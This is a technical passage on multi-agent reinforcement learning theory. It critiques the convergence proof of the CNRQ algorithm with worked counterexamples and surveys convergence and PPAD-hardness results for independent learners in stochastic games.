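Lemma VI closely follows a lemma by Perkins and Leslie. The argument works for their single-agent learner because the values update quickly and the policy slowly, so the policy is almost constant while the values settle. In CNRQ, the policy updates quickly and the values slowly. Swapping these speeds would repair Lemma VI but break the analysis of regret matching, which needs payoffs to stay fixed while play adjusts.

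The preprint also writes the equilibrium set as a function of agent $k$'s table alone. Whether a policy is an equilibrium depends on every agent's payoffs, so the proof must treat the tables of all agents as one system.

### One state, many values

Two agents repeatedly choose A or B in a game with a single state. Each gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 if they choose differently. There are three Nash equilibria: both choose A, both choose B, or each chooses A with probability 1/3 and earns 2/3 on average. A correlated equilibrium can give each agent any value from 2/3 to 2.

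If play stays at an equilibrium worth $v$, the Q-values approach $(1-\rho)\,u(a)+\rho v$. With $\rho=1/2$ this gives:

| Equilibrium | Q-value of both A | Q-value of both B | Q-value of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose A, $v=2$ | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Both choose B, $v=1$ | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mixed, $v=2/3$ | 1.33 | 0.83 | 0.33 |

Lemma VI holds for each row separately, since a fixed policy leads to one table. But such a table exists for every $v$ between 2/3 and 2, so the inclusion has a line segment of rest points instead of a unique one.

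This need not affect play. The rows differ only by a constant, which cancels out of the regrets, so all of them have the same correlated equilibria. If all entries move at the same rate, the difference between any two of them satisfies

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big[Q(a)-Q(b)\big]=(1-\rho)\big[u(a)-u(b)\big]-\big[Q(a)-Q(b)\big].$$

Because the future value cancels out of the differences, they converge to the correct values. Play therefore reaches the set of correlated equilibria, even if the agents keep moving from one equilibrium to another and the Q-values never settle.

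With separate local clocks, the future value cancels when comparing actions only if it settles. Suppose $\rho=0.9$ and play alternates between long, equal spells of A and B. The agents update the entry for "both A" only during spells of A, so it approaches 2, while the entry for "both B" approaches 1. Exploration updates the mismatch entries during both kinds of spell, so these approach $0.9\cdot1.5=1.35$. According to this table, an agent gains by leaving "both B", although in the real game leaving lowers its payoff by 1.

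The example also shows a problem with the inclusion itself. Perkins and Leslie's theorem requires that velocities can be chosen independently for entries with separate clocks. In CNRQ, the same policy determines the future value in every entry, so the velocities cannot be chosen independently. A correct inclusion would have to let different entries average over different equilibria, as the entries for A and B do here.

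CNRQ may still succeed in the coordination game. Once both agents usually choose A, each regrets the B it occasionally plays while exploring, and the balance equations then put all the non-exploratory weight on A. The same process reinforces B once both agents usually choose B. A run will probably end near one of the first two rows of the table, depending on what happens early on.

The proof does not show that the record of play converges to a single policy. If it does converge, the fixed-policy contraction applies in the limit, and the Q-values converge to that policy's values. Regret matching then makes the policy a stationary correlated equilibrium, up to the error from exploration.

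### Two states, where the equilibrium set moves

With several states, a change in future values can favour one action over another, so the equilibrium set moves with the Q-values. Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (2005), study a small game of this kind. Player 1 decides in state 1 and player 2 in state 2. The player who decides can keep, which leaves the game in the same state, or send, which moves it to the other state. The discount factor is 3/4, and the payoffs are as follows, with player 1's first:

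| | Keep | Send |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, player 1 decides | 1, 0 | 0, 3 |
| State 2, player 2 decides | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

No deterministic stationary policy is an equilibrium. If player 2 keeps, player 1 does better by sending, because it receives 3 per stage in state 2. If player 1 sends, player 2 does better by sending too, to collect another 3 in state 1. But if player 2 sends, player 1 does better by keeping, and player 2's best reply is then to keep. In the only stationary equilibrium, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12.

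We can check this from the Q-values, written here without the factor $1-\rho$. In state 1, player 1's Q-value for keeping is $1+\tfrac34\cdot4=4$. Its Q-value for sending is also 4 if state 2 has value $16/3$ for player 1, since $\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac{16}3=4$. In state 2, player 1's Q-values are 7 if player 2 keeps and 3 if player 2 sends, so the expected value is $16/3$ exactly when player 2 sends with probability 5/12.

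Player 2 is also indifferent, so its own Q-values do not reveal that it should send with probability 5/12. Player 1's Q-values do not reveal it either. Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich (2005), in *Multiagent Value Iteration in Markov Games*, change two of player 1's rewards in a way that leaves every Q-value as it was. Here is one such change:

| | Original game | Changed game |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1's reward for sending in state 1 | 0 | 1 |
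| Player 1's reward when player 2 keeps in state 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Player 1's Q-values in state 2 | 7 and 3 | 7 and 3 |
| Player 1's value of state 2 | 16/3 | 4 |
| Player 2's probability of sending | 5/12 | 3/4 |

The two games have identical Q-tables but different equilibria, so no rule can compute the equilibrium policy from the Q-table alone. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that for every game of this type, there is another with the same Q-table but different equilibria. They suggest that storing state values alongside the Q-values might avoid the problem, and CNRQ does something similar by storing a record of play.

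This affects Theorem II in the CNRQ paper, which concludes that play converges to $\Pi^{ce}(Q^\lambda)$, the set of correlated equilibria of the limiting Q-values. At the equilibrium Q-values of this game, both players are indifferent, so $\Pi^{ce}(Q^\lambda)$ contains every policy, including the one where both always keep. A policy in this set is a stationary correlated equilibrium only if it also produces those Q-values, but the theorem equates being in the set with being a stationary correlated equilibrium.

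### Full steps cycle here, small steps converge

Zinkevich and colleagues apply value iteration to the game. In every round, they recompute all Q-values, pick an equilibrium for them and use it to update the state values. When the values start at zero, both players keep in the first round. Player 1 sends in the second round, both send in the third, only player 2 sends in the fourth, and both keep again in the fifth. The values never converge to those of the stationary equilibrium, whichever equilibrium the rule selects. In 26% of randomly generated games with ten states and three actions per player, none of the selection rules they tried reached a stationary equilibrium.

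Value iteration replaces the whole table in each round, while CNRQ moves it in small steps, and in this game that makes the difference. Let $X$ be player 1's gain from sending instead of keeping in state 1, and $Y$ player 2's gain from sending in state 2, both according to the current Q-values. If all entries move at the same rate, then after a transient phase

$$\frac{dX}{dt}=\begin{cases}\tfrac54-cX & \text{if } Y<0\\ -\tfrac74-cX & \text{if } Y>0\end{cases}\qquad \frac{dY}{dt}=\begin{cases}\tfrac12-dY & \text{if } X>0\\ -1-dY & \text{if } X<0\end{cases}$$

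where $c$ and $d$ depend on the signs of $X$ and $Y$ but always lie between 1/4 and 7/4. The constant terms make the pair $(X,Y)$ circle around zero, and the other terms pull it inwards. To confirm this, let $W=f(X)+g(Y)$, where $f(X)$ is $X/2$ for positive $X$ and $-X$ for negative $X$, and $g(Y)$ is $7Y/4$ for positive $Y$ and $-5Y/4$ for negative $Y$. The constant terms cancel in the derivative of $W$, which leaves

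$$\frac{dW}{dt}\le-\frac14W.$$

Both gains therefore go to zero, and the Q-values converge to those of the stationary equilibrium. The negative result about value iteration does not apply to CNRQ.

Since the limiting Q-values make both players indifferent, the record of play can still keep swinging between keeping and sending. The inclusion only requires the swings to average out to the equilibrium probabilities over longer periods, because otherwise the Q-values would drift away from their limits.

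### Three players whose Q-values circle for ever

With three players, small steps may not be enough. In one example, the players form a ring, and each player's neighbour is the next player in the ring. Play moves from a hub, where nobody has a choice, to state 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. In state $i$, only player $i$ has a choice: "out" leads back to the hub, and "in" leads to its neighbour's state. Player $i$ receives rewards only in its neighbour's state, where it gets $+1$ if the neighbour chooses "out" and $-1$ if the neighbour chooses "in".

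If the discount factor is small, player $i$ cares almost only about the next stage, so it wants to choose "in" when its neighbour chooses "out", and vice versa. Three players in a ring cannot all do the opposite of their neighbours, so in a stationary equilibrium each player randomises, with probabilities close to one half.

Let $x_i$ be player $i$'s gain from "in" over "out" according to its Q-values, divided by the discount factor. If all entries move at the same rate, then after a transient phase and up to small corrections,

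$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=\begin{cases}\;\;\,1-x_i & \text{if the neighbour currently plays “out”}\\ -1-x_i & \text{if the neighbour currently plays “in”}\end{cases}$$

and each player plays "in" exactly when its $x_i$ is positive. At the equilibrium, all three gains are zero. Any small disturbance makes them oscillate, and near the equilibrium each full turn enlarges the oscillation about 18 times. The growth stops at a cycle in which every gain swings between about $-0.62$ and $0.62$ and a full turn takes 2.9 units of the Q-values' time. Nearby solutions converge to this cycle. With a discount factor of 0.1, the neglected terms change the 1 and the $-1$ by at most about 4%, and for small enough discount factors the cycle survives such corrections.

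CNRQ cannot detect any regret along the cycle, because each player always chooses the action with the higher Q-value. Those Q-values are out of date, however, and at every moment at least one player makes the same choice as its neighbour and would do better to change.

The inclusion allows equal rates for every floor $\tau$. The equilibrium Q-values are therefore not a global attractor in this game, and Lemma VI cannot be proved without further assumptions. With separate clocks, an entry moves more slowly while its action is not in use. If its speed depends only on whether its action is in use, the oscillation near the equilibrium still grows by the same factor per turn.

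This calculation describes the average motion. It suggests that CNRQ itself is likely to fail to converge here if it smooths the regrets only slightly, but a full argument would need a simulation or a proof for the random process.

No correction or reply to the CNRQ proof appears to have been published. In November 2026, D'Andrea and Light cited the paper without objection as having established convergence to the set of stationary correlated equilibria. They also argue that standard decentralised learners should generally not be expected to reach stationary equilibria, because these are so hard to compute.

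### Two conditions that close the gap

The simplest case is a game in which actions do not affect the next state, which is true of the uplink experiment but not of the downlink one. The regrets then depend only on immediate rewards, as in the coordination game.

Even in this case, the proof needs one change to the algorithm. With separate clocks, the future terms of different entries can lag by different amounts, as the switching between A and B showed. An agent can avoid this by storing its rewards separately from its estimate of the future. The next state is then a valid sample for every joint action, so one estimate of the future per state is enough. Regret matching uses the learned rewards, which converge, and play approaches the correlated equilibria of each state's one-stage game.

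The second condition allows actions to affect the next state but restricts the equilibria. Suppose that for all Q-tables that can arise:

- all correlated equilibria of the auxiliary game in a state give agent $k$ the same value $v_k(s,Q)$, and
- this value is non-expansive, meaning that $|v_k(s,Q)-v_k(s,Q')|$ is at most the largest difference between the two sets of tables, taken over all agents and entries.

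The target for agent $k$'s entry is then $(1-\rho)\,u_k(s,a)+\rho\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v_k(s',Q)$. If we change the tables by at most $D$, the targets change by at most $\rho D$. The map from tables to targets is therefore a contraction for all agents' tables together, and iterating such a map converges even when entries are updated at different rates. The Q-values converge to a single set of tables $Q^*$ for every positive floor. Play approaches $\Pi^{ce}(Q^*)$, and since all policies in this set have the same values, each of them produces $Q^*$ and is a stationary correlated equilibrium.

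A single agent satisfies both conditions because its value for a state is its largest Q-value there. Two players with exactly opposed interests also satisfy both. The coordination game violates the first condition. The two-state game violates the second, because a tiny change in player 2's Q-values makes player 2 send instead of keep, and player 1's value for state 2 then jumps from about 7 to about 3.

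Recent theorems on two time scales need similar assumptions. D'Andrea and Light report that Chandak and colleagues (2025) assume contractions on both time scales, while Chandak (2026) requires only that the slow map be non-expansive. Both results include convergence rates, but they assume that the fast estimates track a fixed point, which regret matching does not provide.

### How Nash-Q avoids the problem

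Nash-Q, which Junling Hu and Michael Wellman developed, is an earlier algorithm that solves for a Nash equilibrium of the auxiliary game at each update. Its convergence theorem from 2003 makes the missing assumption explicit. Throughout learning, every auxiliary game must have an equilibrium of a special kind, and the agents must use that equilibrium in their updates. One of two kinds will do, but it has to be the same kind throughout:

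- a global optimum, where every agent gets its highest possible payoff, or
- a saddle point, which is a Nash equilibrium where no agent loses if the others deviate.

Either assumption makes the values non-expansive. At a global optimum, agent $k$'s value is its largest Q-value in the state, and changing all entries by at most $D$ changes the largest by at most $D$. For saddle points, let $\sigma$ be one for the tables $Q$ and $\sigma'$ one for $Q'$. Then

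$$Q_k(\sigma)\le Q_k(\sigma_k,\sigma'_{-k})\le Q'_k(\sigma_k,\sigma'_{-k})+D\le Q'_k(\sigma')+D.$$

The first step holds because the others' deviation from $\sigma$ does not hurt agent $k$, and the last holds because agent $k$ cannot gain by deviating from $\sigma'$. Swapping $Q$ and $Q'$ gives the reverse bound.

The coordination game shows why the agents must not switch between the two kinds. "Both A" is a global optimum worth 2. The mixed equilibrium is a saddle point worth 2/3, because an agent that chooses A with probability 1/3 earns 2/3 whatever the other agent does. An algorithm that switched between them would have no contraction. Michael Bowling pointed out in 2000 that the first version of the Nash-Q proof did not account for this.

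CNRQ needs all correlated equilibria to have the same value, which is a much stronger requirement than Nash-Q's assumptions. Those assumptions are not enough for CNRQ because its agents do not select an equilibrium. Even if every auxiliary game has a global optimum, play may approach another equilibrium, such as "both B". However, a CNRQ agent does not need to know the other agents' Q-tables, which a Nash-Q agent needs to compute the equilibrium.

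The assumptions of Nash-Q are hard to check in advance because they apply to every table that arises during learning, not just the final one.

### What constant exploration costs

According to Lemma V, play reaches the exact set of correlated equilibria when the Q-values are fixed. But constant exploration leaves some regret, as it does in a repeated game. If $D$ is the most that an agent's Q-value in a state can change when only that agent switches actions, the length of the vector of positive regrets in that state only falls to $\epsilon D$ or below.

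In the coordination game with $\epsilon=0.1$, suppose both agents choose A except when they explore. Each chooses B in 5% of stages, and it would have gained 2 by choosing A whenever the other chose A, and lost 1 whenever the other also chose B. In terms of rewards, its regret for B stays at

$$0.05\,(0.95\cdot2-0.05\cdot1)=0.0925.$$

Less exploration would reduce this regret, but it would also lower the visitation floor. With four agents and $\epsilon=0.01$, a joint action that all of them otherwise avoid occurs once in 1.6 billion visits to a state. Letting exploration vanish would remove the floor. D'Andrea and Light let it vanish for their learner, but their proof uses a new argument, and their result is for a weaker equilibrium notion.

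### Two exploration rules with different faults

The two exploration rules that the CNRQ paper wrongly equates also differ in smoothness. The rule in the algorithm mixes the regret-matching distribution $\hat p$ with a uniform one, while the rule in the text adds random moves to the Markov chain. Each rule has a property that the proof needs and the other lacks.

With two actions, $\hat p$ depends on the ratio of the two positive regrets, which is not continuous at zero. Except when it explores, a driver in Chicken gives way if it has a regret of 0.001 for daring and none for giving way, and dares if the two regrets are swapped. A tiny change in the stored regrets can therefore reverse the driver's behaviour, so the transition probabilities are not Lipschitz continuous, contrary to Lemma III. Smoothing the positive part of each regret does not help, since the ratio of two small numbers can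 still jump. If both regrets are clearly negative, the chain never switches, so every distribution is invariant and $\hat p$ is not determined.

The altered chain has no such jumps because its random moves keep the denominator of the ratio away from zero. In all of these cases, the driver dares with probability close to one half. But the cancellation in Lemma V fails when play is this close to uniform. In single-state Chicken with $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\mu=15$, two drivers who follow this rule dare about 45% of the time, and their regret for daring stays at about 0.17, above the bound of 0.1 for the other rule.

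The first rule is the better choice because its fault can be fixed. The argument with blocks of stages showed that the visitation floor does not depend on Lipschitz continuity. The inclusion for play can handle the jumps because it allows all invariant distributions where there are several.

### The multipliers need more than convergence for fixed prices

The fuel example showed that agent $k$'s own price may not determine its equilibrium value $\mathcal G_k(\lambda_k)$, because equilibria with different values can exist at the same price. The multiplier step therefore needs all equilibria at a given price to have the same value.

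Uniqueness would still not be enough, because the value also depends on the other agents' prices, which change at the same time. The update moves downhill on $\mathcal G_k$ only if the others' reactions to agent $k$'s price leave $k$'s value unchanged. In a zero-sum game, the values are unique while all prices are zero, but once the agents put prices on different costs, their adjusted rewards no longer sum to zero and uniqueness can fail. A sound proof would have to analyze all agents' prices as one system.

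### What the hardness results rule out

Complexity theory provides independent evidence against a general contraction. If Lemma VI's argument held for equilibria that change with the Q-values, one could solve a known game by repeating two steps: find a correlated equilibrium in every state with a linear program, then recompute the Q-values. Each round would shrink the error by the factor $\rho$. With $\rho=1/2$ and values between 0 and 1, twenty rounds would bring the error below one millionth. Zinkevich and colleagues show that once two successive rounds give nearly the same values, the current policy is nearly a stationary correlated equilibrium. For two players, each linear program is small, so the computation would be fast.

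But this problem is PPAD-hard, so nobody expects a fast method for all games. Two independent papers showed this in 2022. In *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford proved that finding a stationary Nash equilibrium is in PPAD and remains PPAD-hard in turn-based games, where at most one player acts in each state. They also found a polynomial-time method for turn-based games under additional assumptions on the rewards. In *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang also used turn-based games to prove their hardness result for coarse correlated equilibria. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (2025) has since simplified the hardness proof for turn-based games.

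These proofs translate circuits into games. Each variable of the circuit becomes a state, and the probability of a certain action in that state encodes the variable's value. Rewards and transitions give the players an incentive to choose probabilities that satisfy the circuit's gates. The circuit may contain loops, so finding values that satisfy all gates at once is a fixed-point problem, and any equilibrium of the game solves it.

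Farina and colleagues built such games with a single player who controls all transitions, where the players' actions can be correlated. The other player earns 1 for matching the controller's action, so it copies the controller's behaviour. In the main construction, the controller's action does not affect its immediate reward. Its choices therefore depend only on future rewards, and the transitions lead it to choose actions that satisfy the gates' constraints. The problem is hard even with two actions per player, any fixed discount factor of at least 1/16 and below 1, and a constant error tolerance, so the difficulty does not come from very patient players or extreme precision.

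Their strongest result concerns equilibria whose conditions hold in every state, which CNRQ also aims for. If the conditions need to hold only on average over the initial state, hardness at constant accuracy depends on an unproved conjecture, but hardness for a tolerance that shrinks as the game grows does not.

Farina and colleagues looked for a contraction argument and explain why one is unlikely to exist. A well-behaved contraction would place the problem in CLS, the class of problems that belong to both PPAD and PLS, a class of local-search problems. Since the problem is PPAD-hard, all of PPAD would then lie inside PLS, which would be a major surprise. The special cases that escape this conclusion have more structure. For example, the problem is easy if one player controls only the transitions and the others control only the rewards, because the others can then solve each state separately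 and the controller faces an ordinary Markov decision process.

The hardness results restrict how fast an algorithm can converge, but they don't rule out convergence in the limit. A computer could test every policy on a grid of probabilities, then refine the grid and repeat, and it would eventually find policies as close to equilibrium as desired. The search would be slow, since with two players, two actions each and 20 states, a grid with steps of 0.1 already contains about $10^{49}$ policies. A theorem that CNRQ converges, with no bound on the time it takes, would also be compatible with the hardness results.

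The three-player ring poses a different obstacle. It has only four states, and its equilibrium is easy to compute, but the Q-values in the inclusion keep circling that equilibrium indefinitely.

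## In which games do simpler independent learners converge, and to what?

There is no general proof that ordinary independent Q-learning converges to correlated equilibria. In this method, each agent keeps values only for its own actions and treats the other agents as part of its environment. Convergence proofs exist for modified learners or special classes of games, and most of them show convergence to Nash equilibria, which are also correlated equilibria.

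| Game and learner | What each agent uses | Visits required | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum, fictitious play | the rules of the game, the opponent's actions | every state keeps recurring | stationary Nash equilibria |
| Zero-sum, decentralised Q-learning | own rewards and actions | some actions connect any two states; for an exact limit, all actions must | near or exact Nash equilibria |
| Common interest, fictitious play | the rules of the game, the others' actions | every state recurs whatever the agents do | stationary Nash equilibria |
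| Weakly acyclic, Q-learning with constant steps | own rewards and actions | some joint actions connect any two states | a deterministic Nash equilibrium, with high probability |
| Repeated, smoothed Q-learning | own rewards and actions | smoothing keeps every action in use | the equilibrium of a perturbed game |
| Repeated, reweighted regrets | own rewards and actions | exploration keeps every action in use | correlated equilibria |
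| General discounted, layered learning | own action values, or own rewards and actions | a minimum probability for every state if agents see only rewards | approximate coarse correlated equilibria |

### Own-action values can hide regret

An independent Q-learner that plays $a_k$ in state $s$ and moves to $s'$ updates

$$q_k(s,a_k)\leftarrow q_k(s,a_k)+\alpha\Big[(1-\rho)\,u_k(s,a)+\rho\max_b q_k(s',b)-q_k(s,a_k)\Big].$$

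With ten agents and two actions each, this table has two entries per state instead of 1,024. But each entry is an average over the other agents' actions, so the single-agent guarantee holds only while their policies stay fixed. *Asynchronous Decentralized Q-Learning* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2023) cites proofs that the values can fail to converge in small repeated games.

The values can also mislead an agent about its regrets. Suppose two drivers in Chicken have both given way in 80% of stages, crashed in 4%, and had each one-sided outcome in 8%. A driver's average payoff is 4.67 when it dared and 5.64 when it gave way, so giving way looks better. But the driver would have gained 0.64 per stage by daring whenever it gave way. The two averages come from different stages, and those in which it dared contain too many crashes. (If each driver dared independently in 12% of stages throughout,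 they would crash in only 1.4%. A figure of 4% arises when their rates of daring rise and fall together.)

This problem disappears if all policies converge while the agents keep exploring a little. Each agent's Q-table then becomes correct against the others' final policies, and agents that mostly choose their highest-valued actions are close to a Nash equilibrium. It is hard to prove that the policies converge.

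### Zero-sum games with a shared estimate of the future

Leslie, Perkins and Xu (2020), in *Best-response Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, prove convergence in continuous time for two players who know the game. Each state has a mixed strategy $x_i$ for each player and a single estimate $v(s)$ of player 1's future payoff. Player 2 uses $-v(s)$, so the auxiliary game in each state stays zero-sum however wrong the estimate is.

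Let $f(x_1,x_2)$ be player 1's payoff in an auxiliary game, and let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be best responses to the current strategies. The Lyapunov function is what the two players together could gain by deviating:

$$w=f(b_1,x_2)-f(x_1,b_2).$$

If strategies move towards the best responses at unit speed and $v$ is fixed,

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=f(b_1,b_2-x_2)-f(b_1-x_1,b_2)=-w.$$

The terms $f(b_1,b_2)$ cancel because one player's gain is the other's loss. The estimate $v(s)$ is a running average of auxiliary payoffs, so it changes at a rate of order $1/t$ and its effect on this decay shrinks over time. Play approaches an equilibrium of each auxiliary game, and $v$ then converges by a contraction to the values of the stochastic game. The argument works because all equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value and that value is non-expansive in the payoffs. These two conditions would also repair the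 CNRQ proof.

The error in $v$ can shrink more slowly than $1/t$, although Leslie and colleagues also state that it always shrinks at least that fast. Suppose one state pays nothing and leads only back to itself, while another state pays 1, so that an initial estimate of 1 is allowed in both. In the first state $dv/dt=-(1-\rho)v/t$, so the error is $v=t^{-(1-\rho)}$. With $\rho=0.9$, it shrinks like $t^{-0.1}$.

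In a second version, the players move through the states and revise their beliefs about each other only in the current state. Because they know the game, they still update $v$ in every state. The theorem for this version assumes that every transition has positive probability whatever the players do. The values and strategies then converge in probability over long windows of time, meaning that for any small $\mu$ and late enough $t$, they stay within $\mu$ of their targets from time $\mu t$ to $t$ with probability above $1-\mu$.

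### When the two players' estimates do not sum to zero

Players who learn separately have no shared $v$. Each computes its future payoff assuming it will respond optimally, so both can overestimate their payoffs at once. The auxiliary games are then no longer zero-sum, and the cancellation above fails. Ozdaglar and colleagues describe a Lyapunov function that handles this case.

Fix a state, and let $\bar Q(a)=Q_1(a)+Q_2(a)$ be the sum of the two players' estimates, with $Z=\max_a|\bar Q(a)|$. Let $\bar v$ be the sum of the payoffs that the players expect from their best responses. If $Z=0$, then $\bar v$ is just the function $w$. The new Lyapunov function is

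$$W=\max(0,\;\bar v-\lambda Z),\qquad 1<\lambda<1/\rho.$$

On the fast time scale the Q-values are constant, and the same calculation as before gives

$$\frac{d\bar v}{dt}=\bar Q(b_1,b_2)-\bar v\le Z-\bar v.$$

So $\bar v$ falls below $\lambda Z$ whenever $Z$ is positive, but it can't fall below $-Z$, because best responses earn at least as much as current play. On the slow time scale, the rewards cancel out of the sum, and $\bar Q(s,a)$ moves towards $\rho$ times the average of $\bar v$ at the next state. This target is therefore at most $\rho\lambda$ times the largest $Z$ in any state. Since $\rho\lambda<1$ (for example, 0.945 when $\rho=0.9$ and $\lambda=1.05$), the sums shrink to zero. Once the games are nearly zero-sum, the rest of the proof follows Shapley's value iteration.

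Under asynchronous updates, convergence depends on how often play visits each state and joint action. When the players know the game, they update all Q-values of a state at each visit, so the beliefs and Q-values in that state share one visit count. Because the slower Q-value update is a contraction, it is enough that play visits every state infinitely often. If the players learn from sampled transitions, each joint action has its own count, and the counts within a state must remain comparable so that the Q-values change more slowly than the beliefs.

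Whether states recur depends on the game. Ozdaglar and colleagues distinguish games in which any state can be reached from any other under all sequences of actions, which guarantees recurrence, from games in which this holds only for some sequences. In the latter, recurrence is guaranteed only if the players explore.

### Decentralised Q-learning from rewards alone

Sayin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games*, remove the need to see the opponent's actions. Each player stores a value $q(s,a_k)$ for each of its own actions and a separate value $v(s)$ for each state. It chooses actions with probabilities

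$$p(a_k)\propto\exp\big(q(s,a_k)/\theta\big),$$

where a higher temperature $\theta$ means more exploration. After playing $a_k$ and moving to $s'$, it updates

$$q(s,a_k)\leftarrow q(s,a_k)+\min\Big\{1,\frac{\gamma(\phi(s))}{p(a_k)}\Big\}\big[u_k+\rho\,v(s')-q(s,a_k)\big].$$

It also moves $v(s)$ towards $\sum_b p(b)q(s,b)$ with a smaller step. (Rewards here lack the factor $1-\rho$.)

Dividing by $p(a_k)$ is the main difference from ordinary Q-learning. An action with probability 0.05 gets an update in about one visit out of twenty, but the division makes each update twenty times as large. Once the cap of 1 no longer binds, all action values in a state change at the same average rate, $\gamma(\phi(s))$. The values then contain enough information about the opponent's strategy to replace the beliefs used in fictitious play, and the Lyapunov function for unequal estimates applies again.

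If the temperature approaches a positive limit $\theta$, it is enough that some sequence of actions connects any two states. The long-run error in the state values is then at most $\theta\xi g$. Here $\xi$ is the largest value over all states of $\ln(m_1m_2)$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the players' numbers of actions, and

$$g=\frac{2+\lambda(1-\rho)}{(1-\lambda\rho)(1-\rho)}.$$

With two actions each and $\rho=0.9$, the bound is at least $291\,\theta$. For rewards of size at most 1, the values lie between $-10$ and 10. The bound is below 1 only at temperatures under 0.0035. At that temperature, an action whose value is 1 lower than the other's has a probability of about $10^{-126}$, so the agent will never try it in practice. The actual error may be much smaller than the bound, but the bound gives no useful guarantee at temperatures where exploration is noticeable.

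For exact convergence, the temperature must go to zero, and every state must remain reachable whatever the players do. The temperature must also fall slowly enough that dividing by $p(a_k)$ doesn't produce huge steps. Sayin and colleagues suggest a logarithmic schedule. In their five-state simulation of this case, with $\rho=0.6$, the temperature starts at 0.07 and would still be 0.066 after a million visits to a state. The simulated values approach the equilibrium values, but the temperature is almost constant, so the experiment barely tests the effect of cooling.

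Besides the values, weighted averages of each player's mixed strategies converge to a near or exact Nash equilibrium. A player that faces an opponent with a fixed strategy learns a near or exact best response. *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) later gave finite-sample bounds for a related payoff-only learner. These bounds apply to the latest strategies, not just to averages.

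### Common-interest games

When all agents have the same rewards, an agent that improves its own payoff improves everyone's. *Best-Response Dynamics and Fictitious Play in Identical Interest Stochastic Games* (Baudin, 2021) uses this to prove convergence to stationary Nash equilibria. The agents know the game and observe one another's actions.

For each state, let $f_s$ be the payoff of current play in the auxiliary game and $v_s$ the slower estimate of the state's value. The estimate moves towards $f_s$ at rate $k_s$, so $dv_s/dt=k_s(f_s-v_s)$. The payoff $f_s$ changes for two reasons: play moves towards best responses, which can only raise it, and the estimates for later states change. If $h_s=\max(0,v_s-f_s)$ is the amount by which the estimate is too high, then

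$$\frac{dh_s}{dt}\le-k_sh_s+\rho\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s)\,k_{s'}h_{s'}.$$

In the synchronous system all rates equal some $k$, and the largest overestimate $h$ satisfies $dh/dt\le-(1-\rho)kh$. An estimate falls only while it is too high, so from any point on it can fall by at most $h/(1-\rho)$ in total, where $h$ is the current value. Since each estimate is also bounded, it must converge. The agents' remaining gains from deviating then vanish, because otherwise they would keep raising the payoffs.

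The same argument works if the agents update strategies only in visited states but update the estimates $v_s$ everywhere at a common rate. In the fully asynchronous system, agents update both only in visited states. Baudin uses the theory of Perkins and Leslie to replace the visits with update rates that stay above a positive constant, assuming that every state recurs whatever the agents do. The proof then requires a discount factor $\rho$ below one divided by the number of states, so below 0.1 with ten states. Baudin conjectures that convergence holds for all discount factors, and simulations support this.

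Adding the inequalities for all states shows where such a condition comes from. A fast fall in $v_{s'}$ can create overestimates in every state that leads to $s'$, while those states correct themselves slowly. The coefficient of $k_{s'}h_{s'}$ in the derivative of the sum is

$$-1+\rho\sum_sP(s'\mid s),$$

and the sum of probabilities can be as large as the number of states. If actions do not affect transitions, fixed weights avoid the restriction. Choose $y_{s'}=1+\rho\sum_sy_sP(s'\mid s)$, which has a positive solution for every $\rho<1$. Then $\sum_sy_sh_s$ falls at a rate of at least $\sum_sk_sh_s$. When actions do affect transitions, the right weights can change during learning, and this argument no longer works.

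Baudin and Laraki (2022) prove convergence for a family of discrete-time procedures in common-interest games and for the continuous-time dynamic in both common-interest and zero-sum games. These results don't guarantee convergence to a good equilibrium. For example, suppose two agents each get 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. If each agent initially chooses A less than a third of the time, best-response dynamics end with both choosing B.

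### Agents that revise their policies at different times

Agents can also handle moving targets by keeping their policies fixed for long phases. Each agent can then learn its action values against nearly fixed opponents and revise its policy at the end of the phase. Earlier such algorithms required all agents to revise at the same time. Yongacoglu and colleagues let each agent choose its own schedule, provided the longest phase is at most $R$ times as long as the shortest.

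Each agent sees only the state and its own actions and costs. Every state must be reachable from every other through some sequence of joint actions, and every agent explores with a small constant probability. At the end of a phase, an agent keeps its policy if it is nearly optimal under its current Q-values. Otherwise, it either keeps the policy with some probability, called inertia, or switches to one that looks nearly optimal.

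The Q-update uses a constant learning rate because old data become harmful when another agent changes its policy. With an ordinary average, 10,000 outdated samples still have half the weight after 10,000 new ones. With a constant step of 0.01, the old estimate has less than 1% of the weight after 500 updates. The constant step leaves some noise in the estimates, so the agents accept policies that are only nearly optimal.

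The theorem covers weakly acyclic games, in which a sequence of single-agent best responses leads from any deterministic policy to a deterministic equilibrium. Repeated Chicken is weakly acyclic because if both drivers dare, one of them gives way, and if both give way, one of them dares. The two-state game with "keep" and "send" and the three-player ring are not weakly acyclic because their stationary equilibria require randomisation.

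The proof divides time into active periods, when agents may revise, and quiet periods long enough for everyone's Q-values to recover. Each agent has at most $R+1$ chances to revise in an active period. At an equilibrium, agents with accurate Q-values have no reason to switch. Away from equilibrium, inertia leaves a positive chance that only the next agent on a best-response path switches. The learning errors that cause agents to leave an equilibrium must be rare compared with these moves along the path.

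For any $\eta>0$, if the learning rates are small enough and the phases long enough, the agents' policies form an equilibrium with probability at least $1-\eta$ at every sufficiently late stage. This is weaker than convergence with probability one, because agents may leave an equilibrium and return. The required phases may also be very long. With ten agents, $R=2$ and inertia of one half, the simplest lower bound on the chance that no dissatisfied agent switches in an active period is $2^{-30}$, or about one in a billion.

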